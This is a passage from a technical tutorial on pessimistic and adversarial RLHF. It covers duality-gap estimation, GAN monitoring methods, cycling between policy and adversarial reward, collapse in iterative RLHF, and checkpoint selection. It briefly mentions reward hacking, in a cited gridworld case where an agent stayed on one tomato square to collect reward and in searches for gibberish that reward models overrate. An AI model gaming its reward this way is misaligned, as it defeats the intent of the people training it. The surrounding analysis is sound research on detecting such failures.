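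That certificate doesn't show that training reached the pessimistic solution. If we fix the preference model at the example's maximum-likelihood rewards, response c beats a 56 percent of the time and b 75 percent of the time, so always answering c has a symmetric gap of zero. Yet that policy has the lowest worst-case reward. Estimating the gap in a reward–policy game requires both players' best responses, because one player chooses responses and the other chooses a reward. The same is true of P3O, where the preference model is an adversary.

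The gap under a learned preference model can also differ from the gap under real human preferences. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, draw N responses from a base model, compare every pair with a learned preference model, and solve the resulting game exactly. They prove that the true gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error and C is a coverage coefficient equal to one over the probability of the base model's least likely response. They also construct cases in which every algorithm has a gap of at least εC/2.83.

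With four equally likely responses and an error of 0.05, the upper bound is 0.60, and the hardest case has a gap of at least 0.07. For a language model, the coefficient is so large that the upper bound is useless. It already reaches about a million for a response of only 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half. The experiments measured win rates against reference answers, which rose, for example, from 62.9 to 73.5 percent on a summarization dataset. This is useful evidence of quality, but the reference answers are one fixed opponent, and a stronger one might still beat the policy.

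### What researchers learned from GANs

Much of the practical experience with estimating duality gaps comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce realistic data, such as images, and a discriminator to tell the generated data from real data. Its loss curves are hard to interpret because each network can undo the other's progress.

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed the duality gap as a replacement. They freeze the generator and train a copy of the current discriminator against it for a fixed number of steps, then freeze the discriminator and train a copy of the generator. They split the data into three sets: one for training the GAN, one for finding the best responses, and one for calculating the gap, so that memorization can't inflate it.

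On toy datasets made of 8, 20 or 25 clusters, the estimated gap fell to zero when training succeeded. It was large and often oscillated when the generator kept jumping between clusters. In another test, the generator learned to draw only one kind of handwritten digit and then stopped changing. The gap levelled off above zero, so a tester who looked only for a stable curve would have missed the failure. A policy that has settled on always answering c could produce equally stable logs.

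Grnarova and colleagues also separately report one half of the gap, the generator's loss against its strongest discriminator. Estimating it requires only samples from the generator. The equivalent for a language model is the policy's worst-case advantage, which a tester can estimate even for methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

#### Searches that stall

Gradient-based searches can miss large gains. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) point out that a search starting from the current networks cannot move if the gradients there are zero. The estimated gap is then zero, even if a player could gain by moving further away. To address this, they add a small amount of random noise to the starting weights of the network being trained. In their experiments on toy data, the new estimate separated successful training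 from failed training better than the original.

Noise helps a search leave a saddle point, but it may not be enough on a wide plateau. Suppose a policy answers c except for one time in a million, when it answers a, and the current reward is 0.85 for a and −1.21 for c. Switching to a would gain 2.06, but the gradient for a is proportional to the probability of a, so a thousand steps at a learning rate of 1 would raise a's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by only about 0.002. Making a as likely as c would take a change of about 14. Starting another search from the reference policy, where a is still fairly likely, avoids this problem.

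Li and colleagues saw the gradient norm of SPIN fall from about 10,000 to about 0.0001 while training a language model, which could cause such a stall. A search started from those weights might yield almost no gain, so at least one search should start from different weights.

#### Games without a saddle point

GANs can also work well without reaching a saddle point. In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) trained a GAN on small photographs until it produced good images, then trained only the generator against the frozen discriminator. The generator's loss improved, so the original pair was not a saddle point, but the images got worse.

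Their proximal gap allows the discriminator to respond to each new generator, with a penalty for moving far from its current position. In the notation of the reward game, the current reward r gives a rival policy π′ the score

A_κ(π′, r) = min over r′ in R of [A(π′, r′) + κ · distance(r, r′)²]

The proximal gap uses A_κ instead of A in the search for the best rival policy. A very large κ holds the reward fixed and gives the ordinary gap. When κ is zero, the adversary responds freely to every rival, and the gap is the difference between the best worst-case value any policy can achieve and the worst-case value of the policy being checked.

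In the two-model reward class described earlier, the max-min value is 0.52 and the min-max value is 0.85, so every pair has an ordinary gap of at least 0.33. A test that required a gap of zero would reject even the correct max-min policy. At κ = 0, that policy's gap is zero. In the main example, the policy that always answers c still has a gap of 1.64 at κ = 0.

This check requires a nested search because every rival policy needs its own adversary. If the specified solution is a max-min policy, the κ = 0 version is the right target, but comparing more than a handful of rivals may be impractical for a language model.

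### A procedure for language models

Here the tester should apply the three-way split to the prompts on which the policies write responses, rather than to the preference comparisons. The comparisons define the reward set, so every fresh adversary has to fit the same ones as the original.

1. Reserve two groups of prompts that the run never used, one for finding best responses and one for scoring them.
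2. Take the policy and the adversarial reward from the same checkpoint and freeze both.
3. Search for policies that score higher on the frozen reward, using the first group of prompts. Keep the current policy among the candidates.
4. Train fresh adversaries against the frozen policy on the same prompts, at the preference loss that the specification allows. Keep the current reward among the candidates if it meets that limit.
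5. Select the best candidate for each player, calculate both gains on the second group of prompts, and report them separately with confidence intervals.

#### Finding the policy's gain

With a KL penalty, the best achievable score has a formula:

max over π of { E_π[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) } = τ · log E_ref[exp(r(y)/τ)]

The expectation on the right is the partition function, the constant that makes the best policy's probabilities add up to one. To estimate it, the tester samples K responses from the reference policy, scores them, and averages exp(r/τ). The tester then takes the logarithm and subtracts the current policy's penalized reward to get that policy's gain. Averaging the gain over prompts gives the figure for the whole model.

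A useful cross-check needs only the policy's own responses. Calculate

s(y) = r(y) − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

If the policy is a best response to r, then s(y) is the same for every response to a given prompt. If it is nearly a best response, the amount it could gain by switching to the best response is roughly the variance of s(y) across responses to the same prompt, divided by 2τ. At τ = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.05 means a gain of about 0.01. This check can't detect a highly rated response that the policy never writes.

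Best-of-n sampling gives another estimate. In a game without a KL penalty, the tester measures how much higher the policy's best-of-n responses score on average than its ordinary ones. In a KL-penalized game, sampling from the reference policy is easier. The resulting best-of-n policy has a KL divergence from the reference of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so subtracting τ times this amount from its average score gives a conservative estimate of its penalized score. For n = 64 and τ = 0.1, the deduction is 0.32.

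A short fresh training run searches more widely, because it can move towards responses that neither policy normally writes. Ideally, the tester starts one run from the current policy and another from the reference policy. The searches for high-scoring gibberish discussed earlier are best-response searches of this kind. A neural reward model probably overrates some strange text, so the exact gap without a KL penalty may be large for almost any real run. The tester should therefore report the gap within stated search limits, such as a number of training steps or a KL budget.

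#### Finding the adversary's gain

The other half of the formula is the lowest advantage that any fresh adversary from the previous section reaches on the reserved prompts. These adversaries have to obey the specification's limits on rewards. If one uses a larger architecture than the run allowed, the estimated gap applies to a larger game. That game may be more relevant to safety, but a failure in it doesn't show that the optimizer failed in the original one.

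### Why a small estimate is not proof

The true gap is a maximum over policies minus a minimum over rewards. A search that misses the best policy makes the first term too low, and one that misses the worst reward makes the second term too high. Both errors reduce the estimated gap. Sidheekh and colleagues found slightly negative estimates in their 2020 experiments, although the true gap is never negative. Including the current policy and reward among the candidates largely prevents negative estimates.

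The estimate of the partition function adds another downward error. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected logarithm of a sample average is lower than the logarithm of the true average. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Zhong, 2026) analyses the same effect in a different setting, where a reward depends on the logarithm of an answer's frequency among K samples. The average error there is approximately −(1 − q)/(2Kq) for an answer with probability q. With 16 samples and an answer that appears 20 percent of the time, the estimate is about 0.125 too low on average.

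The corresponding error is about −τv/(2K), where v is the variance of exp(r/τ) divided by its squared mean. It is negligible when rewards vary little relative to τ. With τ = 0.1 and the adversarial reward from the KL-penalized example, 16 samples give an error of only −0.005.

Rare responses cause much larger errors. Suppose the reward model gives one response a reward of 2 and all others 0, and the reference policy produces that response with probability 1 in 10,000. At τ = 0.1, the best penalized score is 1.08. A sample of 64 responses misses the rare one 99.4 percent of the time, which makes the estimate exactly 0. Best-of-64 sampling misses it just as often. The tester would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

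Occasionally the estimate is too high. If the rare response appears once in those 64 samples, the estimate is 1.58. Averaging over many prompts nearly eliminates this risk. The sample average of exp(r/τ) is unbiased for each prompt, so if we divide each average by its true value and multiply the ratios, the expected product is 1. As with the held-out likelihood ratios, the product has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding 20. With m prompts, the average estimate therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of being too high by more than τ · log(20)/m. For 500 prompts and τ = 0.1, that margin is 0.0006.

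A large estimate is strong evidence against convergence if the best responses satisfy the game's constraints and the confidence interval excludes small values. A small estimate shows only that the searches for best responses found little improvement.

A small estimated gap is more convincing if the same estimator gives a large one for a policy–reward pair that should have it, such as an ordinary RLHF policy with its maximum-likelihood reward. If the estimate is almost zero there too, the fresh adversaries are probably too weak, or the policy avoids poorly covered responses for some other reason. Planting a known error in the reward model can help distinguish these explanations.

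### Measured gaps in preference games

Chen and colleagues' measurements are among the clearest because their games were small enough to calculate the gap exactly. They used random preference matrices with 10 responses for policies stored as a table of probabilities, and 100 responses for neural policies, which were three-layer networks with 10 units in each hidden layer. They tuned each algorithm on 100 matrices, choosing settings first by how many games converged and then by how small the final gap was.

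Their method, optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), shifts probability towards responses that beat the current policy and uses the previous step to anticipate the next one. With tabular policies, its gap shrank exponentially in every game they tested. They cut the plots off at 0.000001 because of limited numerical precision. At that gap, the best rival wins at most 50.00005 percent of comparisons. With neural policies, OMWU also did better than the other algorithms, but its gap was noisy.

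Three of the competing algorithms, SPPO, MPO and ONPO, solve a smaller optimization problem at every step. With at most 10 gradient steps for each inner problem, all three failed to converge, even after an extensive search over settings. They also took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that 10 inner steps may have been too few. If so, a gap estimate that uses only a few gradient steps for each best response could easily fail too, because 10 steps were too few even for these small problems, which have just 10 or 100 possible responses.

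The study is limited evidence about language models. The theorem behind OMWU requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability, and the authors built most of their matrices to have one. They lacked the resources to repeat the experiment on a language model. The preference model was also fixed, so none of these gaps is evidence about an adversarial reward.

### A KL penalty changes the gap

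In the same experiments, by contrast, the gaps of the algorithms with a KL penalty fell and then levelled off at a value that depended on the penalty coefficient (0.001). These algorithms did converge, but to the solution of the penalized game, while Chen and colleagues measured the gap of the original game.

If the reference policy is uniform, no response can beat the policy at the solution of the penalized game by more than the penalty coefficient times the logarithm of the number of responses. The duality gap of the original game is then at most twice that, or 0.005 for 10 responses and 0.009 for 100.

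In the reward–policy example with a uniform reference policy, the difference between the gaps in the penalized and original games depends strongly on τ. The solution of the penalized game has a gap of zero in that game at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 1, but its gap in the original game is about 0.02 at τ = 0.1 and 0.37 at τ = 1. At τ = 1, the policy answers a 55 percent of the time, b 31 percent and c 14 percent, with rewards of 0.59, 0 and −0.76. The gap is 0.37 because the policy scores only 0.22, while always answering a would score 0.59.

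Conversely, the 95/5 mixture and its saddle-point reward have no gap in the original game but a gap of 0.76 in the penalized game at τ = 1.

For a language model, the difference can be much larger. If π solves the penalized game, the most another policy π′ could gain in the original game is

τ · [KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

Suppose π′ always gives the same 200-token response, and the reference policy assigns each token a probability of one half. The KL divergence of π′ from the reference policy is then 139 nats, so at τ = 0.05 its penalty is almost 7 reward units. A tester who leaves out the penalty may therefore reject a run that solved its intended game perfectly. The gap should use the penalty in the specification, with the same τ and reference policy. The policy's worst-case reward without the penalty is still worth reporting separately, because it shows how much protection the policy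 provides.

### Costs and units

Sampling takes relatively little compute. With 500 prompts and 64 responses for each, the tester generates and scores 32,000 responses. A pairwise preference model takes more, because comparing every pair of 64 responses requires 2,016 comparisons per prompt, or about a million in total. Hosseini and colleagues list this quadratic growth in comparisons with the number of responses as a limitation of their method.

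Training from scratch usually takes most of the compute needed to estimate the gap. Ten fresh adversaries, each trained for as long as the original, need about ten times as much compute as the run's reward training. Most projects could do that only for the final checkpoint and perhaps one or two earlier ones.

The tester can monitor the rest of a run with less compute by searching only among saved checkpoints instead of training new opponents, as Grnarova and colleagues tried with generators and discriminators. With 20 saved policies, 20 saved rewards and one response from each policy to each of 500 prompts, this search takes 200,000 scoring passes. The tester should exclude rewards that break the limit on preference loss. Sidheekh and colleagues objected in 2020 that the worst opponent may never have appeared during training, so the search can reveal a gap but can't rule one out.

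The gap also needs a meaningful unit. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the adversary's gain into a change in predicted preferences, which is often easier to judge than the raw number. For the policy that always answers c, a gain of 1.64 lowers the predicted chance that c beats b from 61 to 23 percent.

To compare runs, the tester can divide each run's gap by the gap at the start of training. In the example, the starting gap is 1.10, for a policy that always answers b paired with the maximum-likelihood reward. The gap falls to 2 percent of that value when the policy always answers a against the saddle-point reward, and rises to 149 percent when it always answers c. Both measurements need the same reward set and equally strong searches. Dividing by the spread of the current adversarial reward is less reliable, because the adversary changes that spread during training. A tester who prefers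 to divide by a standard deviation should use that of the maximum-likelihood reward's scores on a fixed set of baseline responses.

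## Detecting cycling and choosing which policy to keep

If the duality gap is still large late in a run, the players may need more training, or they may be circling the solution without getting closer, in which case more training won't help. Circling also makes the choice of checkpoint important, because two checkpoints from the same run can behave very differently.

### Why the players chase each other

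In the simplest game that shows this, the adversary chooses a number x to make the product xy small, and the policy chooses a number y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. In the three-response example, x stands for the reward of c minus the reward of a, and y stands for the policy's share of c minus its share at the solution. When x is positive, the policy gains by raising y. Once y is positive, the adversary gains by lowering x, and once x is negative, the policy gains by lowering y again.

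Gradient descent–ascent trains both players in small steps, the adversary down its gradient and the policy up its own. With step size η and simultaneous updates,

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx

Squaring the two equations and adding them gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this result to explain why GAN training oscillates even without noise. Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles in about 139 updates, as the players circle the solution a little more than twice. Reducing the step size to 0.01 only delays the doubling to about 13,900 updates.

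### Updates that bound or damp the cycle

Adversarial training often alternates updates, so that the policy responds to the adversary's new reward. On this game, alternating updates keep x² + y² − ηxy exactly constant, so the players neither diverge nor converge. With a step size of η = 0.1, their distance from the solution varies by about 5 percent.

Unequal learning rates alone don't stop the cycling. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that alternating updates stay bounded if the geometric mean of the two rates is small enough, but also that they stay away from the solution. On the objective xy, making the adversary's rate 1,000 times the policy's, the ratio in ATAC, makes the adversary's swings about 32 times as wide as the policy's. A fast adversary does help when a data-fit penalty gives it a single best response to track,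 because the policy is then climbing its own worst-case reward, and that process doesn't cycle.

Penalties damp the motion directly. Suppose each player in the game xy receives a penalty of 0.05 times the square of its own number, which is roughly how a KL penalty behaves near the reference policy. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution halves every 139 steps instead of doubling. But a KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which usually isn't the solution of the original game.

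Optimistic updates and the related method of extrapolation don't have that bias. Extrapolation takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. On xy with η = 0.1, this gives exactly the same update as the penalty above, except that the pull is towards the game's own solution, wherever that lies. Optimistic updates avoid computing the extra gradient by reusing the previous one. They step along 2g_t − g_(t−1), where g_t is the current gradient.

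| Update on xy, step size 0.1 | Long-run behavior | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Doubles every 139 steps | 145 |
| Alternating | Circles forever | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Simultaneous, both players penalized | Halves every 139 steps | 0.007 |
| Extrapolation | Halves every 139 steps | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | Halves every 137 steps | 0.006 |

The preference loss provides some damping in the weighted reward game by penalizing the adversary. In the three-response example with λ = 0.108, training with very small updates at equal rates spirals inwards, and each lap is about a quarter the size of the one before. Most of that damping comes from the hundred comparisons of a. The preference loss adds no damping for responses that no annotator compared, so cycling is most likely among responses with poor coverage.

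Using neural networks doesn't prevent cycling. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies players whose strategies are the outputs of non-convex functions, and finds that gradient descent–ascent can still cycle around the hidden solution. It can also stop where one of those functions is flat, so a run that has stopped moving may be far from a saddle point.

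### The cycle in the three-response example

Damping depends on small steps. If each player trains to a full best response before the other moves, the hard-limit game immediately enters the cycle described earlier.

| Round | Policy | Adversary's reward for a | Adversary's reward for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always a | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Always c | 0.85 | −1.21 |
| 3 | Always a | 0.41 | 1.10 |
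| 4 | Always c | 0.85 | −1.21 |

The training log would look excellent even though the third policy is identical to the first. Under the reward each new policy was trained on, c beats the policy it replaces 67 percent of the time, and a beats the policy it replaces 89 percent of the time.

Averaging these policies gives half a and half c, with a worst-case reward of about −0.20. That is far below both the solution's 0.43 and the 0.41 from always answering a. Each player reacted only to the other's latest move, so the policy alternated between a and c, which is the only reason they got equal shares.

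The average policy becomes useful if the adversary responds to the average of the policies so far and the policy responds to the average of the adversary's rewards so far. If the policy starts with c, it then chooses a in every round from the second to the tenth. After ten rounds, the average policy gives c 10 percent of the time and has a worst-case reward of 0.42, although the latest policy always gives a.

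No-regret updates also work, and only one player needs them if the other always plays its best response to the first player's current choice. The theoretical algorithm of Ji and colleagues works this way, and its policy step size has to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the planned number of rounds. Doubling the length of a run therefore requires reducing the step size by about 30 percent.

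Alternating gradient steps also give good averages. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap of the averaged players shrinks like 1/T over T steps if some solution gives every option a positive probability. The paper's computer-assisted bounds suggest that the gap shrinks only like 1/√T with simultaneous updates, so halving it takes four times as many steps instead of twice as many. If every solution gives some option zero probability, the paper proves the 1/T rate only for play that is already near a solution. This weaker result is the one that applies to the three-response game, where b gets no probability, and probably to language models, where most possible responses would get none.

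The bounds on probabilities matter here. In the unbounded game xy, the average of 1,000 simultaneous updates is about 1.4 from the solution, which is further than the starting point. The average of alternating updates is within about 0.02 of the solution.

#### Replay buffers

With a replay buffer, the adversary trains against something close to an average of past policies. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a language model against a critic that tries to tell expert answers from the model's own. Their method, RARO, draws some of the critic's training examples from a buffer of all past answers, so that the critic can still recognize earlier ones. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a buffer with several discriminator steps per policy update and a limit on extreme rewards.

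Those are imitation games, where forgetting is a mistake by the adversary. In the pessimistic game, a's reward recovers when the policy moves to c because the adversary has a limited allowance and shifts it to c. A buffer would make the adversary split its allowance across past policies. This would slow the cycling, but the resulting reward would no longer be the worst case for the current policy, so a tester would still need a fresh adversary to measure the worst case.

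### Signs in the logs

The clearest sign of cycling is that the policy lags behind the reward. In the game xy, the policy's share of c peaks a quarter of a cycle after the reward gap in favor of c does. A plot of one against the other traces a loop. Their correlation over a full cycle is close to zero when computed without a delay, so the tester should correlate the two series at a range of delays.

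To record both series, the tester saves a fixed set of responses in each style that appears during training, then logs their rewards under the current adversary and their log-probabilities under the current policy. Logging requires no new sampling, so the tester can repeat it every few steps.

Another sign of cycling is that the policy returns to earlier styles. On fixed prompts, it might write long, heavily formatted answers, then short ones, then long ones again. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe an imitation game in which a discriminator learns to penalize features that occur suspiciously often in the model's responses. They count this as a benefit because it discourages the model from collapsing onto a few kinds of answer. But if the discriminator stops penalizing the old style as it learns to penalize the new one, the policy can return to the old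 style.

KL divergence from the reference policy can miss cycling. With a uniform reference policy, always answering a and always answering c both have a divergence of 1.10 nats, so the logged value would stay flat if the policy switched between them. Comparing checkpoints with one another avoids this problem.

The gold reward may also rise and fall periodically, but only if the styles differ in true quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows a similar pattern without adversarial training. In one of its environments, a small simulated garden, an agent should water every tomato plant once, but the ordinary RLHF baseline at one point learned to reward entering any square with a tomato, so the agent stayed on one square. Across the study's environments, the true reward fell when new preferences arrived and rose again in later rounds. A periodic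 gold reward can therefore come from the label-collection schedule, so the tester should check whether the peaks line up with it.

The last sign appears in a table of win rates for every pair of checkpoints, scored by one fixed judge. If the true rewards of a and c are 0.85 and −1.21, the four policies in the cycle give this table.

| Later checkpoint | Wins against 1 | Wins against 2 | Wins against 3 |
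|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (always c) | 11% | | |
| 3 (always a) | 50% | 89% | |
| 4 (always c) | 11% | 50% | 11% |

Checkpoint 4 loses to two earlier checkpoints and ties with the other. A table scored by each checkpoint's own adversarial reward would not show this, because each new policy would beat the one before it.

Common summaries of training stability can miss a slow cycle. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) reports the average KL divergence, the average step-to-step change in the objective, the spread of reward scores and the variance of the policy's entropy over time. These are reasonable measures of rough training, but an objective that completes a cycle between −1 and 1 every 1,000 steps changes by only 0.004 per step on average, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produces an average change of 0.11.

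### Telling a cycle from other patterns

| Pattern | Gold reward | Similarity to an early checkpoint | Later checkpoints against earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Rises and falls repeatedly, or stays flat if the styles are equally good | Falls, then recovers | Losses half a lap apart, ties a full lap apart |
| Noise | Varies in no particular order | Varies within sampling error | Results change when the judge scores new samples |
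| Overoptimization | Peaks, then keeps falling | Keeps falling | Losses grow with distance |
| Slow drift | Changes little | Keeps falling slowly | Close to 50% |

Checkpoint spacing can make cycling look like slow drift over a few hundred steps. Suppose a cycle takes 63 steps and the tester saves a checkpoint every 60. Each checkpoint then falls three steps earlier in the cycle than the one before, so the saved policies appear to take 1,260 steps to complete a cycle.

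Detecting cycling requires more than two checkpoints per cycle, and about eight show its shape. The cycle's length isn't known in advance, so the frequent logs of fixed responses should come first. The tester can then save checkpoints at intervals of about an eighth of the cycle length estimated from those logs, for at least three cycles. Slightly irregular spacing protects against a misleading match between the checkpoint interval and the cycle length.

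Noise limits how small a cycle the tester can detect. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the tester scores 40 evenly spaced checkpoints on separate prompts and looks for a regular wave of any length, pure noise will produce a wave of more than 1.7 points above and below the average only about 5 percent of the time. A win rate that swings from 47 to 53 percent should therefore stand out. This calculation assumes independent errors. Training runs also drift slowly, which can look like part of a lap, so the test requires three laps.

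Short interventions give more convincing evidence than plots. The tester can freeze the adversary at a saved checkpoint and continue to train the policy. A cycle should then stop as the policy settles into whichever style the frozen reward favors, while overoptimization should continue. The tester can also restart with both learning rates halved. If gradient steps drive the cycle, each cycle should then take about twice as many steps.

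### Collapse in iterative RLHF

Some runs get steadily worse because of a different feedback loop. In iterative RLHF, developers collect new preference labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them, so the policy influences the data that determines its future reward.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. If θ is the policy's parameters, φ*(θ) the reward model after retraining, and J the policy's penalized reward, the full gradient is

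dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

Ordinary RLHF uses only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the parameter-steering term, measures how the policy's current responses change the reward model's later scores. Suppose the reward model overrates a response. If the policy produces it often, annotators will mark it down and the retrained model will score it lower. The parameter-steering term accounts for this later drop, which reduces the policy's incentive to produce the response from the start. Without the term, the policy keeps moving towards whatever the current reward model overrates.

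New labels should correct many such errors, so the loop doesn't always lead to collapse. Gauthier and colleagues found collapse particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one could substantially improve ordinary training. In their main simulation, the reward model also learned only from the last ten rounds, because its buffer held 50 samples and each round added 5 new ones.

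Foresighted policy optimization (FPO) addresses this by adding an estimate of the missing term to the score used to select responses. One version requires the true preferences to calculate how much the reward model overrates a response. A more practical version compares two successive reward models and penalizes responses that the newer one scores lower.

They tested both versions with a 1-billion-parameter language model, choosing the best of eight responses at each of 500 iterations. On 817 test questions, the version with true preferences won 63 percent of its decided comparisons with ordinary iterative RLHF. The practical version won 55 percent, with ties on 374 questions. The first result is partly due to the selection step using preferences that ordinary training couldn't use. The second result is weak evidence, since its one-sided p-value is 0.029 and a two-sided test would give about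 0.057. The win rates also compare trained models only with each other, so they don't show how far performance had fallen under ordinary training.

This account doesn't apply directly to the pessimistic game. In the weighted version, both players have the same objective, and at the adversary's best response a small change in the reward model has no first-order effect on that objective, so the steering term is zero. The term is nonzero if the policy's payoff omits the data-fit penalty, as in SPAC's formal game, or if the run adds new labels on the policy's own responses. A tester who sees the gold reward fall without recovering should first check whether the preference data changed during the run.

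### What to deploy

A run that cycles leaves several candidates, and the convergence theorems cover few of them.

| Candidate | What the theorems cover | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | Only certain algorithms, under strong assumptions | May come from any point in a cycle |
| Random mixture of checkpoints | Most average-iterate results | Requires every checkpoint to stay available |
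| Averaged weights | Only when the weights are themselves the strategy | Can be very different from the mixture |
| Model distilled from the mixture | The mixture's guarantee, minus the copying error | The copying error needs its own test |

The mixture takes no more computation per response than a single model, but Chen and colleagues cite the storage and computing overhead of deploying an average policy as a reason for wanting last-iterate guarantees. Averaging the checkpoints' next-token probabilities isn't equivalent to the mixture, because a response could then begin in one style and continue in another.

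A mixture's worst-case reward is never below the average of its members' worst-case rewards, because the same reward model has to score all of them. In the cycle, the worst-case rewards of always answering a and always answering c average −0.40, while the mixture's is −0.20. The mixture can still be worse than the best single checkpoint, as it is here.

Averaged weights are easier to deploy, but they have no such guarantee for a neural network. Suppose the log-odds of c against a are −10, −10 and 10 at three checkpoints. The mixture produces c a third of the time, while averaging the log-odds produces it 3 percent of the time, which happens to be close to the pessimistic solution.

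*The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (2018) found that averaging weights improved GANs across many settings, so the method is worth trying. In its analysis of a simple cycle, a uniform average over the whole run converges to the solution, but an exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence, keeps cycling at a smaller amplitude. The longer the average is relative to the cycle, the more the cycle shrinks. With a decay of 0.99, which covers roughly the last 100 steps, a 63-step cycle shrinks to a tenth of its size, while a 6,300-step cycle hardly shrinks.

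Distillation trains one new model on responses sampled from the mixture. If the new model's response probabilities differ from the mixture's by a total variation distance of δ, and rewards lie between −B and B, its average reward under any reward model changes by at most 2Bδ. For B = 5 and δ = 0.02, that is 0.2. A small δ is hard to guarantee for long responses, because an average KL error of 0.001 nats per token over 200 tokens still allows a δ of about 0.32. The tester should therefore train fresh adversaries against the distilled model itself, using the decoding settings planned for deployment. Those settings matter because always choosing the most likely response would turn a 95/5 mixture into a policy that always answers a.

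### When the last iterate has a guarantee

In their survey of alignment games, Cai and colleagues name six preference-game methods with average-iterate guarantees and four with last-iterate guarantees. These games usually have a fixed preference model and policies as both players.

Chen and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for the optimistic method OMWU in this setting. The result requires an equilibrium that uses every response and a learning rate below 1/(2L), where L is the largest difference between any preference probability and one half. Since L is at most one half, any rate below 1 is small enough. After an initial period, the KL divergence from an equilibrium to the last policy shrinks exponentially.

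That initial period can be long, and it often involves oscillation. A good response that the policy almost never gives can take many updates to become common. A response that starts at a probability of one in a million needs about 280 updates if it wins 60 percent of comparisons with the current policy and the learning rate is 0.5. Under the same conditions, a 200-token response whose tokens each start at a probability of one half needs about 2,800 updates. Early oscillation does not prove that the cycle is permanent, because a method that eventually converges can also oscillate at first.

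The proven rate after this period is also slow. It is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With 100 responses, that probability is at most 1/100, so its cube is at most one in a million. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are loose, but the current theorem gives no useful estimate for a language model.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that OMWU's last iterate can take arbitrarily long to converge, so any bound on its convergence time must depend on the particular game. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2025) shows that, in games with two options per player, the best iterate so far converges at a guaranteed rate of T^(−1/6). At that rate, halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps. A single checkpoint chosen at random and used for every response has no comparable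 guarantee, so it is a poor substitute for the best checkpoint or the mixture.

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) study a different game, in which a policy maximizes helpfulness subject to safety constraints and a second player sets the weight of each constraint. The last iterate of their optimistic method converges exponentially when the algorithm can set response probabilities directly. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a KL penalty, a reference policy that gives every response some minimum probability, and at least one policy that meets every constraint by some margin. For neural policies, they prove convergence only to a region around the solution. The size of that region depends on the approximation error and the reference policy's minimum response probability.

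In their two-response example, which uses a KL coefficient of only 0.05, ordinary updates with a step size of 0.6 oscillate, while optimistic updates converge. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that ordinary simultaneous updates would also converge with steps below about 0.24. Their test on a 7-billion-parameter model also used deliberately large steps. The optimistic version reached higher helpfulness and safety scores, which is good evidence that it tolerates large steps, but its adversary was a single constraint weight, and a reward model with a billion weights could behave very differently.

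*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) studies a setting closer to a game with a learned reward. It trains a generator against a reward model that grades reasoning steps and proves that regularized optimistic updates converge, but leaves stability at scale as an open problem. None of these theorems covers the last checkpoint of a neural policy trained against a neural pessimistic reward, so a tester has to measure that checkpoint's worst case directly.

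### Choosing among saved checkpoints

Testers commonly keep the checkpoint with the best evaluation score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, compares stabilization methods for RLHF using the best checkpoint from each run before it collapsed. This can find a good model, but it hides the instability and makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the tester scores each on its own 500 prompts, the highest measured win rate will be about 4 points too high on average. The tester should score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting its quality.

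The relevant score for the pessimistic solution is each candidate policy's worst-case reward under the same set of strong adversaries. In the cycle, this score is higher for the policy that always answers a than for the one that always answers c.

A weighted mixture of the saved policies can do better than either one alone. The tester scores every saved policy under every saved reward that fits the data, then solves for the mixture with the highest worst-case reward in that table. The two rewards from the cycle match those in the two-model class described earlier, so the best mixture is again 84 percent a and 16 percent c. Its worst case is 0.52 in the table but 0.37 over the whole reward set, because a reward between the two saved ones scores it lower.

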